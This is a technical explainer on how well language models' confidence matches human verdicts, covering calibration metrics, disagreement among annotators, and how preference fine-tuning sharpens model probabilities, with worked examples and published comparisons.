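# Calibration of language models when they predict human verdicts

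## What it means for a predicted human verdict to be calibrated

Companies and researchers now use large language models for work that people used to do by hand, such as picking the better of two chatbot answers, deciding whether a post breaks a forum's rules, and labelling sentences for a dataset. In each of these jobs the model is in effect predicting a human verdict, and the prediction is more useful with a probability attached. A model is calibrated when its probabilities match how often its predictions are right. Of a thousand predictions made at 80%, a calibrated model gets about 800 right.

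Calibration comes from older forecasting problems such as weather prediction, for which Glenn Brier published one of the standard scores in the *Monthly Weather Review* in 1950. Rain either falls or it doesn't, but ten people can read the same answer and split six to four in their verdicts. Most of what is specific to predicting human verdicts follows from that difference.

Suppose a model drafts replies to a support desk's customers, and a human reviewer has to approve each draft before it goes out. The reviewer has time for only some of them, so a second model reads every draft, predicts "approve" or "reject", and attaches a confidence. Above some threshold the system acts on the prediction, and below it the system asks the reviewer. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) built a similar system for comparing pairs of model-written texts. A judge model picks the better text,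 and a confidence measure estimates how likely people are to agree. The system keeps the pick only when the estimate clears a threshold, which is set to guarantee a chosen rate of human agreement. Otherwise the pair goes to a stronger model or gets no verdict. If the support desk sends replies that it expects the reviewer would approve 90% of the time, but the true rate is 70%, it sends three times as many replies the reviewer would have rejected as it planned.

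Whether a reply is good and whether reviewers will approve it are different questions. A model could rate a blunt reply as more accurate and still correctly forecast that most reviewers will prefer a friendlier one. Experiments often blur the two questions. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier work that asked models to label sentence pairs and compared the output probabilities with the split among human annotators, without prompting the models to consider that people might disagree. Their own prompts ask for either the most likely human label or the proportion of annotators who would choose it. Jung and colleagues take an intermediate approach, in which a judge model states a preference and they treat the strength of that preference as a forecast of human agreement. This is legitimate, since any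 number can be scored against human verdicts, but a poor score could mean either that the model forecasts people badly or that it was never asked to forecast them.

### Three targets, and why the choice matters

A forecast of a human verdict can be scored against three kinds of outcome. The first is one person's verdict, whether that person is the reviewer on duty or someone drawn at random from the pool. The second is the majority's verdict. The third is the split of verdicts across a population, say 60% for approval and 40% against. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a research competition on learning from disagreement that had separate tasks for the first and third. In one task, participants predicted the label a particular annotator gave to an item, and in the other they predicted the distribution of labels for the item. Jung and colleagues score their judge against the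 majority.

Suppose ten reviewers look at two draft replies. They split 9 to 1 on one and 6 to 4 on the other. The model predicts the majority side both times, each with 95% confidence.

Whether a model is overconfident depends on the target its predictions are scored against. For example, a model might be 95% confident in its predicted verdict on each of two drafts, when 90% of reviewers give that verdict on the first draft and 60% on the second. If the target is the verdict of a randomly drawn reviewer, the predictions are right 75% of the time on average, so the model is overconfident by 20 points. If the target is the majority verdict, both predictions are right, so the model is underconfident by 5 points. If the target is the share of reviewers who give each verdict, the model's implied 95-to-5 split is off by 5 points on the first draft and 35 on the second.

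Real annotations show a similar effect. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports a comparison of the same model outputs with individual human coders and with the majority vote of three, using the same texts and coding instructions. Agreement was generally higher with the majority vote. It also rose when the vote was taken across several models and compared with individual humans, which suggests that agreement rises because voting averages out individual quirks, whether human or model. A model that looks more accurate against majority labels may therefore have learned nothing more about any single reviewer.

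The probability that a majority will approve also depends on how many people vote, even for a forecaster who knows the pool perfectly. If 60% of a large pool would approve a draft, a random panel of three from that pool will favour it about 65% of the time, and a panel of eleven about 75% of the time. The outcome approaches certainty only with a very large panel.

### The argument against calibrating to majority labels

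Most published calibration figures use expected calibration error, or ECE. The recipe is to sort forecasts into bins of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (forecasts in bin ÷ all forecasts) × |share correct in bin − average confidence in bin|

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, start from the requirement that a model should count as perfectly calibrated if it reports exactly the shares in which people divide. They show that ECE, computed against majority labels, violates this requirement. An oracle that knows how the ten reviewers split would give 90% on one draft and 60% on the other. Its top choice always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100%, and the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 and 40 points,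 for an ECE of 0.25. The model that gave 95% to both drafts understates the disagreement, yet its ECE is 0.05, one fifth of the oracle's. The oracle could improve its score only by moving its probabilities away from the real shares.

They tested this on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people per item judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. An oracle with access to the share of people who chose each label got an ECE of 0.25 (it matches the figure above by coincidence). RoBERTa, an older text classifier, got 0.14. They then applied temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides a model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. RoBERTa's ECE dropped to 0.03, which looks like almost perfect calibration. But the average distance between its probabilities and the human shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, on a scale where 0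 is a perfect match and 1 is a total mismatch. The model was badly wrong on fewer items, but it also matched people almost exactly on fewer items.

ChaosNLI is a hard case by design, since it consists of items on which an earlier, smaller group of annotators was close to split. On data where nearly everyone agrees, the oracle's confidence would be near 100% and the problem would mostly disappear. But *Predict the Next Word* (Ilia and Aziz, 2024) found the same reversal when comparing models with people who had each guessed the next word of a passage. Against the most popular human guess, the small language model GPT-2 had a lower ECE (0.20) than a "forecaster" assembled from half of the human guesses (0.57). Yet the human half was closer to the other people's guesses, at a distance of 0.42 compared with 0.64 for GPT-2. Guessing a word is not quite the same as giving a verdict, but the arithmetic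 behind the failure is identical.

In place of ECE, Baan and colleagues propose measures that work on one case at a time. The strictest, DistCE, is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the human shares. EntCE compares only how spread out the two distributions are, and RankCS counts how often the model ranks the options in the same order as people do. For the model at 95%, DistCE is 0.05 on the 9-to-1 draft and 0.35 on the 6-to-4 draft. ECE can't show that the error is larger on the 6-to-4 draft, because it pools the cases first.

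In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) accept the diagnosis but keep ECE and change its target. They draw one annotator's label at random for each case, compute ECE against the drawn labels, and average over 100 rounds of drawing. Against that target the oracle is perfectly calibrated, and ECE measures the overconfidence that a user would meet when the next verdict comes from one person. They also show that recalibrating a model on majority labels can worsen its calibration against this target. In a toy dataset with two clear groups of cases and one ambiguous group on which people split 70 to 30, temperature scaling fitted to majority labels cut ECE against the majority from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised ECE against a random annotator from 6.26% to 9.64%. This happened because fitting to the majority labels pushed confidence on the ambiguous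 cases towards 100%.

This seems the better reading of the original argument. A majority label is the wrong target when it stands in for "the truth" about a case on which people differ. If an organisation decides by panel vote, the panel's majority is the outcome it cares about, and calibrating to it is fine as long as nobody reads the resulting 95% as the share of the panel that will agree. Even when the target is a random reviewer's verdict, a model can have no calibration error and still be wrong about individual cases. A model that gives 75% on both drafts is right 75% of the time, so it has no calibration error, but it is off by 15 points on each draft. The case-by-case measures still detect this.

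They require many verdicts per case, a drawback that Baan and colleagues acknowledge. When ten votes split 6 to 4, the estimated share in the wider population has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, and most datasets have three to five votes per case or only one. Careless answers can also be mistaken for real disagreement. And a single set of shares for each case is a simplification, because the pool may contain subgroups that judge quite differently.

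### Scoring forecasts: calibration and error detection

ECE has a weakness that would remain even if everyone agreed on the verdicts. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the standard example of a model that always reports a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time, which makes it perfectly calibrated. At the support desk, this model would assign every draft the same confidence, so its scores would not help in choosing which drafts to show the reviewer.

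The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the confidence and *y* is 1 if the forecast came true and 0 if it did not. Log loss is the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability given to what happened. It penalizes confident errors much more heavily, so a wrong forecast scores 1.2 at 70% confidence and 4.6 at 99%. Lower is better for both. Both scores are strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probability.

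AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only how well confidence ranks correct forecasts above incorrect ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn correct forecast has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

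In a hypothetical example, twenty drafts each have one reviewer's verdict. Three forecasters make the same predictions and differ only in confidence. Each is right on 9 of the 10 easy drafts and 5 of the 10 hard ones.

| Forecaster | Confidence on easy / hard drafts | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC | Correct among the 10 most confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% / 70% | 0 | 0.210 | 0.611 | 0.50 | 7 on average |
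| B | 90% / 50% | 0 | 0.170 | 0.509 | 0.74 | 9 |
| C | 99% / 80% | 0.195 | 0.219 | 0.693 | 0.74 | 9 |

A and B have the same ECE, but B is clearly better, as the Brier score and log loss show. C is badly overconfident and comes last on three of the four scores, yet a desk with time to review ten drafts does exactly as well with C as with B, because C puts the drafts in the right order. Uniform rescaling that preserves the order of the confidences, such as temperature scaling of a two-way forecast, does not change AUROC. A team can correct C's overconfidence with a modest set of human verdicts, but rescaling does not help A, because A's confidence contains no information about individual drafts.

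The same pattern shows up in measurements. When Jung and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo, a 2024 model, judge pairs of summaries, two ways of reading its confidence gave nearly equal ECE, 0.196 and 0.194, but their AUROC values were 0.731 and 0.548. The second was barely better than chance at finding the judge's mistakes, which ECE alone would not have shown.

Specialists disagree about whether calibration or ranking deserves priority. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less interpretable and less useful in deployment than a calibration score, because it leaves open whether the numbers mean anything. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, recommend the opposite order. They study factual questions, which have a right answer, but the same kind of loss they calculate applies to predicted verdicts. In a simulation with well-calibrated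 confidence and an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. The loss was still about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, and became negligible only at 0.95 or more. Yona and colleagues have the stronger argument when the task is deciding which cases to refer, since a threshold needs only a good ranking and some human verdicts to set it by. A number shown to a person, or multiplied by the harm a mistake would do, has to be calibrated as well.

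### Disagreement and ignorance

A model may give a draft a 60% chance of approval because it has good grounds to expect that six reviewers in ten will approve. It may also give 60% because it has no idea how reviewers treat drafts of this kind, even if all ten would in fact approve. The literature calls disagreement among people aleatoric uncertainty and the model's ignorance epistemic uncertainty. More human verdicts on similar cases reduce the ignorance but not the disagreement. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) gives a formula for separating the two and states that "disagreement is not error", so a model that forecasts a 6-to-4 split on a case that does split 6 to 4 has made no mistake.

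It will still get an unimpressive score if the target is one person's verdict. Let *p* be the share of reviewers who approve. Ni and colleagues treat each verdict as a draw from a Bernoulli distribution, in other words a biased coin that lands on "approve" with probability *p*, and the variance of such a draw is *p*(1 − *p*). A forecaster who reports *q* has an expected Brier score of

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

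The second term disappears when *q* equals *p*, but the first remains. On the 6-to-4 draft the first term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so no forecaster can have an expected squared error below 0.24 without knowing which reviewer will answer. The model that predicts 95% has an expected error of 0.3625 on that draft, of which 0.1225 comes from the gap between *q* and *p*. On the 9-to-1 draft its expected error is 0.0925, close to the minimum of 0.09.

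AUROC has a ceiling for the same reason. In a batch made up half of 9-to-1 drafts and half of 6-to-4 drafts, the oracle that knows every split reaches an AUROC of only 0.70 against randomly drawn reviewers. A disappointing value on a contested task may thus say little about the model, and comparing it with values from factual quizzes is unfair to it. (Published Brier scores also differ in convention. Tao and colleagues compute theirs directly against the human shares, which removes the floor, so that a perfect forecaster gets zero.)

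How much of the uncertainty is irreducible also depends on whose verdict is being predicted. If the reviewer is chosen at random, a model can do no better than predict the 6-to-4 split. If the model is predicting a particular reviewer and has a long record of her verdicts, part of the split may be predictable. For example, the record might show that she always rejects drafts that apologise twice. Some of what looked like disagreement among reviewers would then have come from not knowing her habits. The annotator-level task in the LeWiDi competition relies on this possibility.

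The distinction also affects when to ask a person, and published advice on this can look contradictory. Lail wants expert labels to go to cases where the model lacks knowledge, and he warns that ranking cases by total uncertainty mixes these with cases where experts differ. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend that a model abstain when the uncertainty is aleatoric, and that its developers turn to further training or to looking up more information when it is epistemic. Which advice fits depends on why the person is being asked. Lail's rule suits a team that wants to learn how a population divides, because the team gains little from one more vote on a case already known to be split. The support desk needs a particular reviewer's decision on a particular draft. For that purpose, a known 6-to-4 split is an excellent reason to ask, because the best possible forecast would be wrong four times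 in ten and the reviewer's answer settles the matter.

### Where the confidence number comes from

Token probability is the most direct source of a model's confidence. Before a model writes "approve", it assigns a probability to every token (a word or word fragment) that could come next, and the share that falls on "approve" rather than "reject" serves as the confidence. This method needs no extra question, but the user needs access to the probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that choices such as which tokens count as the answer change the result.

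Verbalized confidence is a number the model writes when prompted for one, as in "80% sure that the reviewer will approve". It can be obtained through any chat window, but it is sensitive to the wording of the prompt and, according to *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026), often mis-scaled. To predict what share of a population would choose each option, the prompt can ask for a percentage for every option, which gives a verbalized distribution.

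Sampled agreement is the share of runs that give the most common verdict when the same prompt is run several times with some randomness. The measure is coarse, since the ten runs that Ni and colleagues use allow only steps of ten percentage points. Ten identical outputs show that the model is consistent, but this is not by itself evidence that ten reviewers would agree.

For a single draft, these methods might give 97%, 80% and ten runs out of ten. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense ask researchers to state which signal they tested, because a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its verbalized confidence is not, or vice versa.

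## Why preference fine-tuning could distort confidence: the theoretical argument

Developers train a base model to predict each next token of text, using log loss. Suppose the training text contains many records of drafts like the 6-to-4 one, each followed by one reviewer's "approve" or "reject". A model that gives "approve" a probability of *q* has an expected loss of −0.6 ln *q* − 0.4 ln(1 − *q*). The loss is lowest at *q* = 0.6, where it is 0.67, and rises to 1.23 at *q* = 0.95, so training favours the probability that matches the share of reviewers who approve.

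Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, use this to explain why base models are often well calibrated. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of questions and right on 60% of them. Lowering its confidence across the whole group would be an easy way to reduce its loss. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. Their explanation assumes that training finds these easy improvements, which is a fairly weak assumption. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) makes a similar argument, but it considers only a single rescaling of the model's larger probabilities, so its guarantee is weaker than a low ECE.

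Even for base models, the argument applies only to cases like those in the training text, and people who post their verdicts online may judge differently from the reviewers at the support desk. It also requires the model to be able to estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each possible answer. A model that reasons step by step often can't do this, and Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models became underconfident on maths problems when they reasoned first.

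### The Bradley-Terry model

Preference fine-tuning replaces log loss on text with a reward. In the usual form of RLHF, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score highly. Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score *r* and sets

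P(a person prefers A to B) = exp(*r*(A)) ÷ [exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))]

Only the gap between the reward model's scores for two replies matters, and it equals the log-odds of the preference. If 60% of people prefer a friendly reply to a blunt one, the gap is ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41. Developers fit the scores to individual verdicts using log loss, which is lowest for this pair when the gap is 0.41, so this stage still rewards accurate probabilities.

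### What training on the reward does to the probabilities

The incentive changes when the language model starts training on the reward. Suppose 60% of people prefer a friendly reply and 40% prefer a blunt one. If the model writes each reply in those proportions, a random reviewer will prefer the one it wrote to the other only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If it always writes the friendly reply, the figure is 60%. A forecaster should match the shares, but a model trained on the reward does better by always writing the reply most people prefer. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the reason to expect poor calibration after RLHF. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that if nothing in the training limits this effect, even a 51-to-49 split leads the model to give the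 majority's answer every time.

In practice, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which limits how far the model can exploit flaws in the reward model. Write π₀(*y*) for the starting model's probability of answer *y* and π(*y*) for the new one. Training maximises

Σ π(*y*) *r*(*y*) − β Σ π(*y*) ln(π(*y*) ÷ π₀(*y*))

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution has moved from the old one, and β sets the price of moving. At the optimum, shifting a sliver of probability from B to A must bring no net gain. The shift gains *r*(A) − *r*(B) in reward per unit of probability, and it costs β × [ln(π(A) ÷ π₀(A)) − ln(π(B) ÷ π₀(B))] in penalty. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

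ln(π(A) ÷ π(B)) = ln(π₀(A) ÷ π₀(B)) + (*r*(A) − *r*(B)) ÷ β

This holds for every pair of answers, so the new probability is proportional to the old one times an exponential of the reward:

π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*) ÷ β)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to the Gibbs distribution in statistical physics and to control theory in the 2000s. The formula also applies to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

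For the friendly and blunt replies, with a reward gap of ln 1.5, the formula gives these probabilities of writing the friendly reply:

| β | Starting model at 60% | Starting model at 50% | Starting model at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61% | 51% | 41% |
| 1 | 69% | 60% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 98.9% | 98.3% | 97.5% |

At β = 1, a model that starts at 60% ends with odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, or 69%. At β = 0.1, the reward multiplies the odds by 1.5 ten times, raising them to about 87 to 1, or 99%, so the model's starting probability has little effect on the result.

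Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. In their example, 80% of people prefer one answer, and at β = 0.1 the tuned model gives it with a probability of 99.9999%. They expect token probabilities to be badly calibrated as a result, because the model becomes highly confident in almost everything it writes. (A value of β means little without the scale of the reward, since doubling both leaves the optimum unchanged. These figures assume Bradley-Terry scores.)

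### Majority labels exaggerate agreement before training starts

Many reward models are trained only on majority verdicts. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that it is standard to collect several verdicts on each pair and keep only the majority's. As with the review panels described earlier, this exaggerates agreement. If 60% of people prefer the friendly reply, the majority of a random panel of five will favour it about 68% of the time. The reward gap that best fits many such labels is therefore 0.77, nearly twice the correct 0.41. A model that was equally likely to write either reply before tuning would then write the friendly one 68% of the time at β = 1 and 99.95% at β = 0.1.

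Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, analyse the general case for simple classifiers. A classifier fitted to majority votes is roughly calibrated to the probability that a majority picks a label, so its log-odds are too large for individual votes, by a factor that grows with about the square root of the number of labellers. The same classifier fitted to every individual vote is calibrated to individual labellers. The proof assumes that labellers vote independently and that the classifier has the right form. When the form is wrong, fitting to majority votes can be the safer way to work out which label is more likely.

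Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on either the majority labels or all the labels from a dataset with four annotators per pair. On pairs where no annotator rejected the majority's choice, the model trained on majority labels gave its favoured answer an average probability of 79%, compared with 67% for the model trained on all labels. The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but models trained on all labels were still too decisive on divided pairs.

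### Does the penalty cause the collapse?

Xiao, Li and colleagues call the extreme case "preference collapse", in which the tuned model practically ignores minority preferences. They attribute it to the KL penalty, which ties the tuned model to a starting model not yet aligned with people's preferences. Even with a perfect reward model, the tuned model reproduces the share of people who prefer each answer only if the penalty's weight β is 1 and the starting model gives the answers equal probability. If the starting model gives an answer zero probability, the tuned model does too.

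When they drew two answers from the starting model, a version of Llama-2-7B, it usually gave one of them nearly all of their combined probability. They suspect that length is responsible, because an answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so answers of different lengths can have very different probabilities. Length matters less for a predicted verdict, which may be a single word such as "approve".

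*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) disputes this diagnosis, arguing that the pressure towards collapse comes from maximising expected reward and that the penalty only counteracts it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) goes further and presents the penalty as a safeguard, because it keeps some probability on every answer the starting model could give. Both sides start from the same formula and differ mainly in what they compare the penalty with. Training with a penalty sharpens the probabilities less than training without one, but a penalty of β = 0.1 is far too weak to preserve a 60-to-40 split. The expected-reward account seems to describe the cause more clearly. The dispute matters little for calibration, since a probability of 99.9999% is about as wrong as 100% on a question where human verdicts split 80 to 20.

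Slocum and colleagues also attribute the distortion to the KL penalty, but they show how to separate its effects. The penalty combines an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability across answers, with a cross-entropy term, which penalizes answers to which the starting model gives low probability. Standard training gives both terms the weight β. If the entropy bonus has its own weight α, the optimum becomes proportional to π₀^(β/α) × exp(*r* ÷ α). With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the model that started at 60% now ends at 61%.

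In practice, they got the best results with α between β and 1, and they suggest noisy data as a reason. If people disagree because some of them made mistakes, favouring the majority removes errors. This defence of sharpening is weaker when people disagree for other reasons. In the two preference datasets that Zhang and colleagues studied, more than 75% of disagreements involved matters such as answer length or an ambiguous prompt, which are hard to dismiss as mistakes.

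### From the model's answers to its forecasts

The argument so far implies that a model will write the friendly reply 99% of the time, but it does not predict how the same model will answer when someone asks what share of reviewers would prefer that reply. Requests to forecast human verdicts may be rare in preference data. If they are, any distortion of the forecasts has to come from generalisation, meaning that habits learned on ordinary answers carry over to forecasts.

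Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, argue that a model that has learned to strongly favour one of two answers also puts too much probability on one of the options A to D in multiple-choice questions, whether or not that option is correct. This is their interpretation of overconfidence in four fine-tuned models, and they do not prove it. Their questions are also factual, so applying the argument to predictions of human verdicts is even less certain.

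Their formal results concern whether calibration can be restored. They use as a threshold the highest accuracy a model can reach with an ECE of zero, and argue that models below it can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy, while models above it cannot. This limit can apply only to a network's own token probabilities, because anyone can keep a model's answers and get an ECE of zero by using its overall accuracy as the confidence for each one, as forecaster A did in the earlier table.

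If the training data include forecasting prompts, the effect on calibration depends on the form of the answer. Suppose raters reward a forecast of "approve" or "reject" when it matches their own verdict. On a draft that six in ten raters would approve, the model will learn to answer "approve" almost every time, and its token probability will overstate the agreement. If the prompt instead asks for a percentage and raters prefer accurate ones, training will concentrate the model's probability on writing "60%", which doesn't harm calibration because 60% is the correct forecast.

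Preference fine-tuning can also distort the confidence that a model states as a number. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached random confidence scores to answers and passed them to reward models. When two copies of an answer differed only in their confidence score, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher score, even if people had rejected the answer. Training a model on such a reward would teach it to state high confidence regardless of how likely its answer is to be correct.

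Reinforcement learning does not have to sharpen the model's distribution. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that, with a suitable reward, the optimum of the same penalised objective can be a chosen target distribution. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a Brier penalty to the reward for a correct answer. A model that is right with probability *p* and states *p* as its confidence then has an expected reward of *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², so it gains from being accurate and from stating its confidence truthfully. Using log loss instead could favour wrong answers. A model that is right half the time would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, but could get 0 by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence.

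Fine-tuning can also sharpen a model's token probabilities without erasing the information they carry about people's verdicts. In an ideal case, the starting model's probabilities match the share of reviewers who give each verdict, and the reward gap equals the log-odds of those shares. At β = 0.1, fine-tuning then multiplies every log-odds by 11. A draft that splits reviewers 6 to 4 ends at odds of about 87 to 1, and one that splits them 9 to 1 ends at about 31 billion to 1. Both are far too confident, but their order is unchanged, and dividing the log-odds by 11 recovers the original shares exactly. Measuring confidence by how often repeated runs agree would lose most of this information, because ten runs on the 6-to-4 draft would all give the same verdict 89% of the time.

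This may be part of why Tian and colleagues found that, on factual questions, the confidence fine-tuned models wrote down was often better calibrated than probabilities estimated from ten samples. No single rescaling can undo the distortion if the reward also depends on something unrelated to the reviewers' verdicts, such as tone, because the distortion then varies from case to case.

The formula also doesn't show how close a real model comes to the optimum, since developers can stop training early. Nakkiran and colleagues say they have no reason to expect calibration after RLHF or DPO, "although our theory does not preclude it". When β is small, theory gives good grounds to expect sharper probabilities for answers that the reward covers. For forecasts of human verdicts, it offers a plausible mechanism for distortion but no estimate of the size of the effect. Measuring the effect requires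 testing the same model on cases with known human verdicts, before and after fine-tuning.

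## Comparisons of models before and after fine-tuning

The earliest comparisons used exam-style questions with a known right answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave models multiple-choice questions and measured the probability of each option's letter. Their largest base models were well calibrated in this format. After RLHF the models looked badly miscalibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5, which divides every log-odds by 2.5, largely fixed the problem on three tests. On a question with two options, this correction turns a confidence of 99% into 86%. The result fits the uniform sharpening described earlier, but it came from a quick side experiment, and the paper warns that more intensive reinforcement learning might harm calibration in ways that changing the temperature can't fix.

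OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known comparison. Two plots show GPT-4's confidence against its accuracy on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The base model's confidence generally matched its accuracy. Post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after the base stage, "hurts calibration significantly". The two versions scored equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, so the model seems to have lost calibration without losing knowledge. Developers have mostly stopped publishing such plots. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. Outsiders can't make the comparison themselves for closed models whose base versions are not public.

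Tian and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama-2-70B, an open model, with three sets of factual questions. RLHF generally raised ECE. It also lowered a score for the model's accuracy on its most confident answers. Like AUROC, this score does not change when the model's confidences are rescaled.

None of these studies tested predictions of human verdicts. A model can be overconfident about chemistry and still accurately predict how people will split over a blunt reply, or the reverse.

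### Human choices in psychology experiments

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) presents Psych-201, a dataset of about 208,000 participants and 26 million responses from hundreds of experiments. Each record is a plain-text transcript of one person's session, with the instructions, everything the person saw and every response. In one experiment, people decided whether words such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" exist in English. In others, they made moral judgments about vehicle dilemmas, or decided whether a sentence was grammatical or an email was a phishing attempt. These judgments resemble the support desk's verdicts fairly closely. Many of the other experiments are gambling and learning tasks, in which people act more than they judge.

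Binz and colleagues compared post-trained models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families with their own base versions. They scored each model by log loss, based on the probability it gave to each human response after reading the transcript up to that point. Post-trained models did worse, with an average Cohen's *d* (the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the individual values) of 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step, and 0.07 for models extended to handle images. These differences are slight, since even 0.2 is conventionally a small effect, but they are very consistent, with the base model doing better in almost every direct comparison.

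The gap between base and instruction-tuned models has grown across generations of Qwen, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same period, so the gap may have widened only because the tuned models improved less, not because they became worse at predicting people. The trend also comes from a single company's models.

Log loss penalises both overconfidence and favouring the wrong verdict. Suppose six reviewers in ten would approve a draft and the base model gives approval a probability of 60%. If fine-tuning raises this to 95%, the model becomes overconfident, but approval is still its most likely answer. Lowering it to 30% would make rejection the most likely answer, even though most reviewers would approve. If fine-tuning had only made the model less random, its most likely answer would stay the same, so it would show only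 overconfidence.

Binz and colleagues tested whether lost randomness alone explains the extra loss of post-trained models. In the experiments with a fixed set of options, they counted how often each model's top choice matched the person's choice. Post-trained models were less accurate than their base versions. Lost randomness can't be the only cause, because it would not change a model's top choice. Fine-tuning must also have changed which response some models assign the highest probability, and adjusting the temperature can't undo that. The test does not show how much of the extra loss comes from overconfidence. One could estimate this by fitting a temperature to each model on some of the responses and measuring how much of the gap remains on the rest.

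Telling the models about the participant, including age, nationality, education and questionnaire answers where available, hardly changed the predictions of either base or instruction-tuned models. The effects were between −0.02 and 0.02.

### Calibration on individual verdicts

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, directly measured the calibration error of the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models on five multiple-choice tasks. In each task, the model sees a description and some answers from one source, usually one person, and predicts the next answer. The answers include opinions on political questions, responses to the World Values Survey, judgments about which numbers fit a hidden rule, preferences between two chatbot replies, and choices of flights. Confidence is the token probability of the option the model predicts. The predictions are scored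 against individual answers, so the objection to computing ECE against majority labels does not apply.

The table lists ECE for the base model, the instruction-tuned model and a model trained with Sorensen and colleagues' proposed method, in that order.

| Task | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political opinions | 0.069 / 0.239 / 0.116 | 0.050 / 0.198 / 0.032 | 0.084 / 0.055 / 0.037 |
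| World Values Survey | 0.015 / 0.223 / 0.006 | 0.020 / 0.191 / 0.017 | 0.012 / 0.024 / 0.005 |
| Number game | 0.029 / 0.163 / 0.015 | 0.026 / 0.108 / 0.027 | 0.024 / 0.017 / 0.028 |
| Chatbot preferences | 0.041 / 0.194 / 0.020 | 0.046 / 0.189 / 0.048 | 0.075 / 0.049 / 0.046 |
| Flight choices | 0.040 / 0.271 / 0.011 | 0.035 / 0.228 / 0.038 | 0.070 / 0.038 / 0.046 |

The instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen models were worse calibrated than their base versions in all ten comparisons, usually by a factor of four or more. Much of this looks like overconfidence. In the number game, Gemma's accuracy barely changed after tuning (from 64% to 66%), but its log loss rose from 0.71 to 1.80, where always predicting 50% would score 0.69.

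The chatbot preferences are the closest match to the support desk's problem. Tuning raised Gemma's accuracy on them from 38% to 45%, perhaps because preferences of this kind are what developers train chat models on. Its calibration error rose nearly fivefold all the same. A team that checked only accuracy would have picked the tuned Gemma model and got much worse probabilities. (Qwen's accuracy on this task fell from 52% to 46%.)

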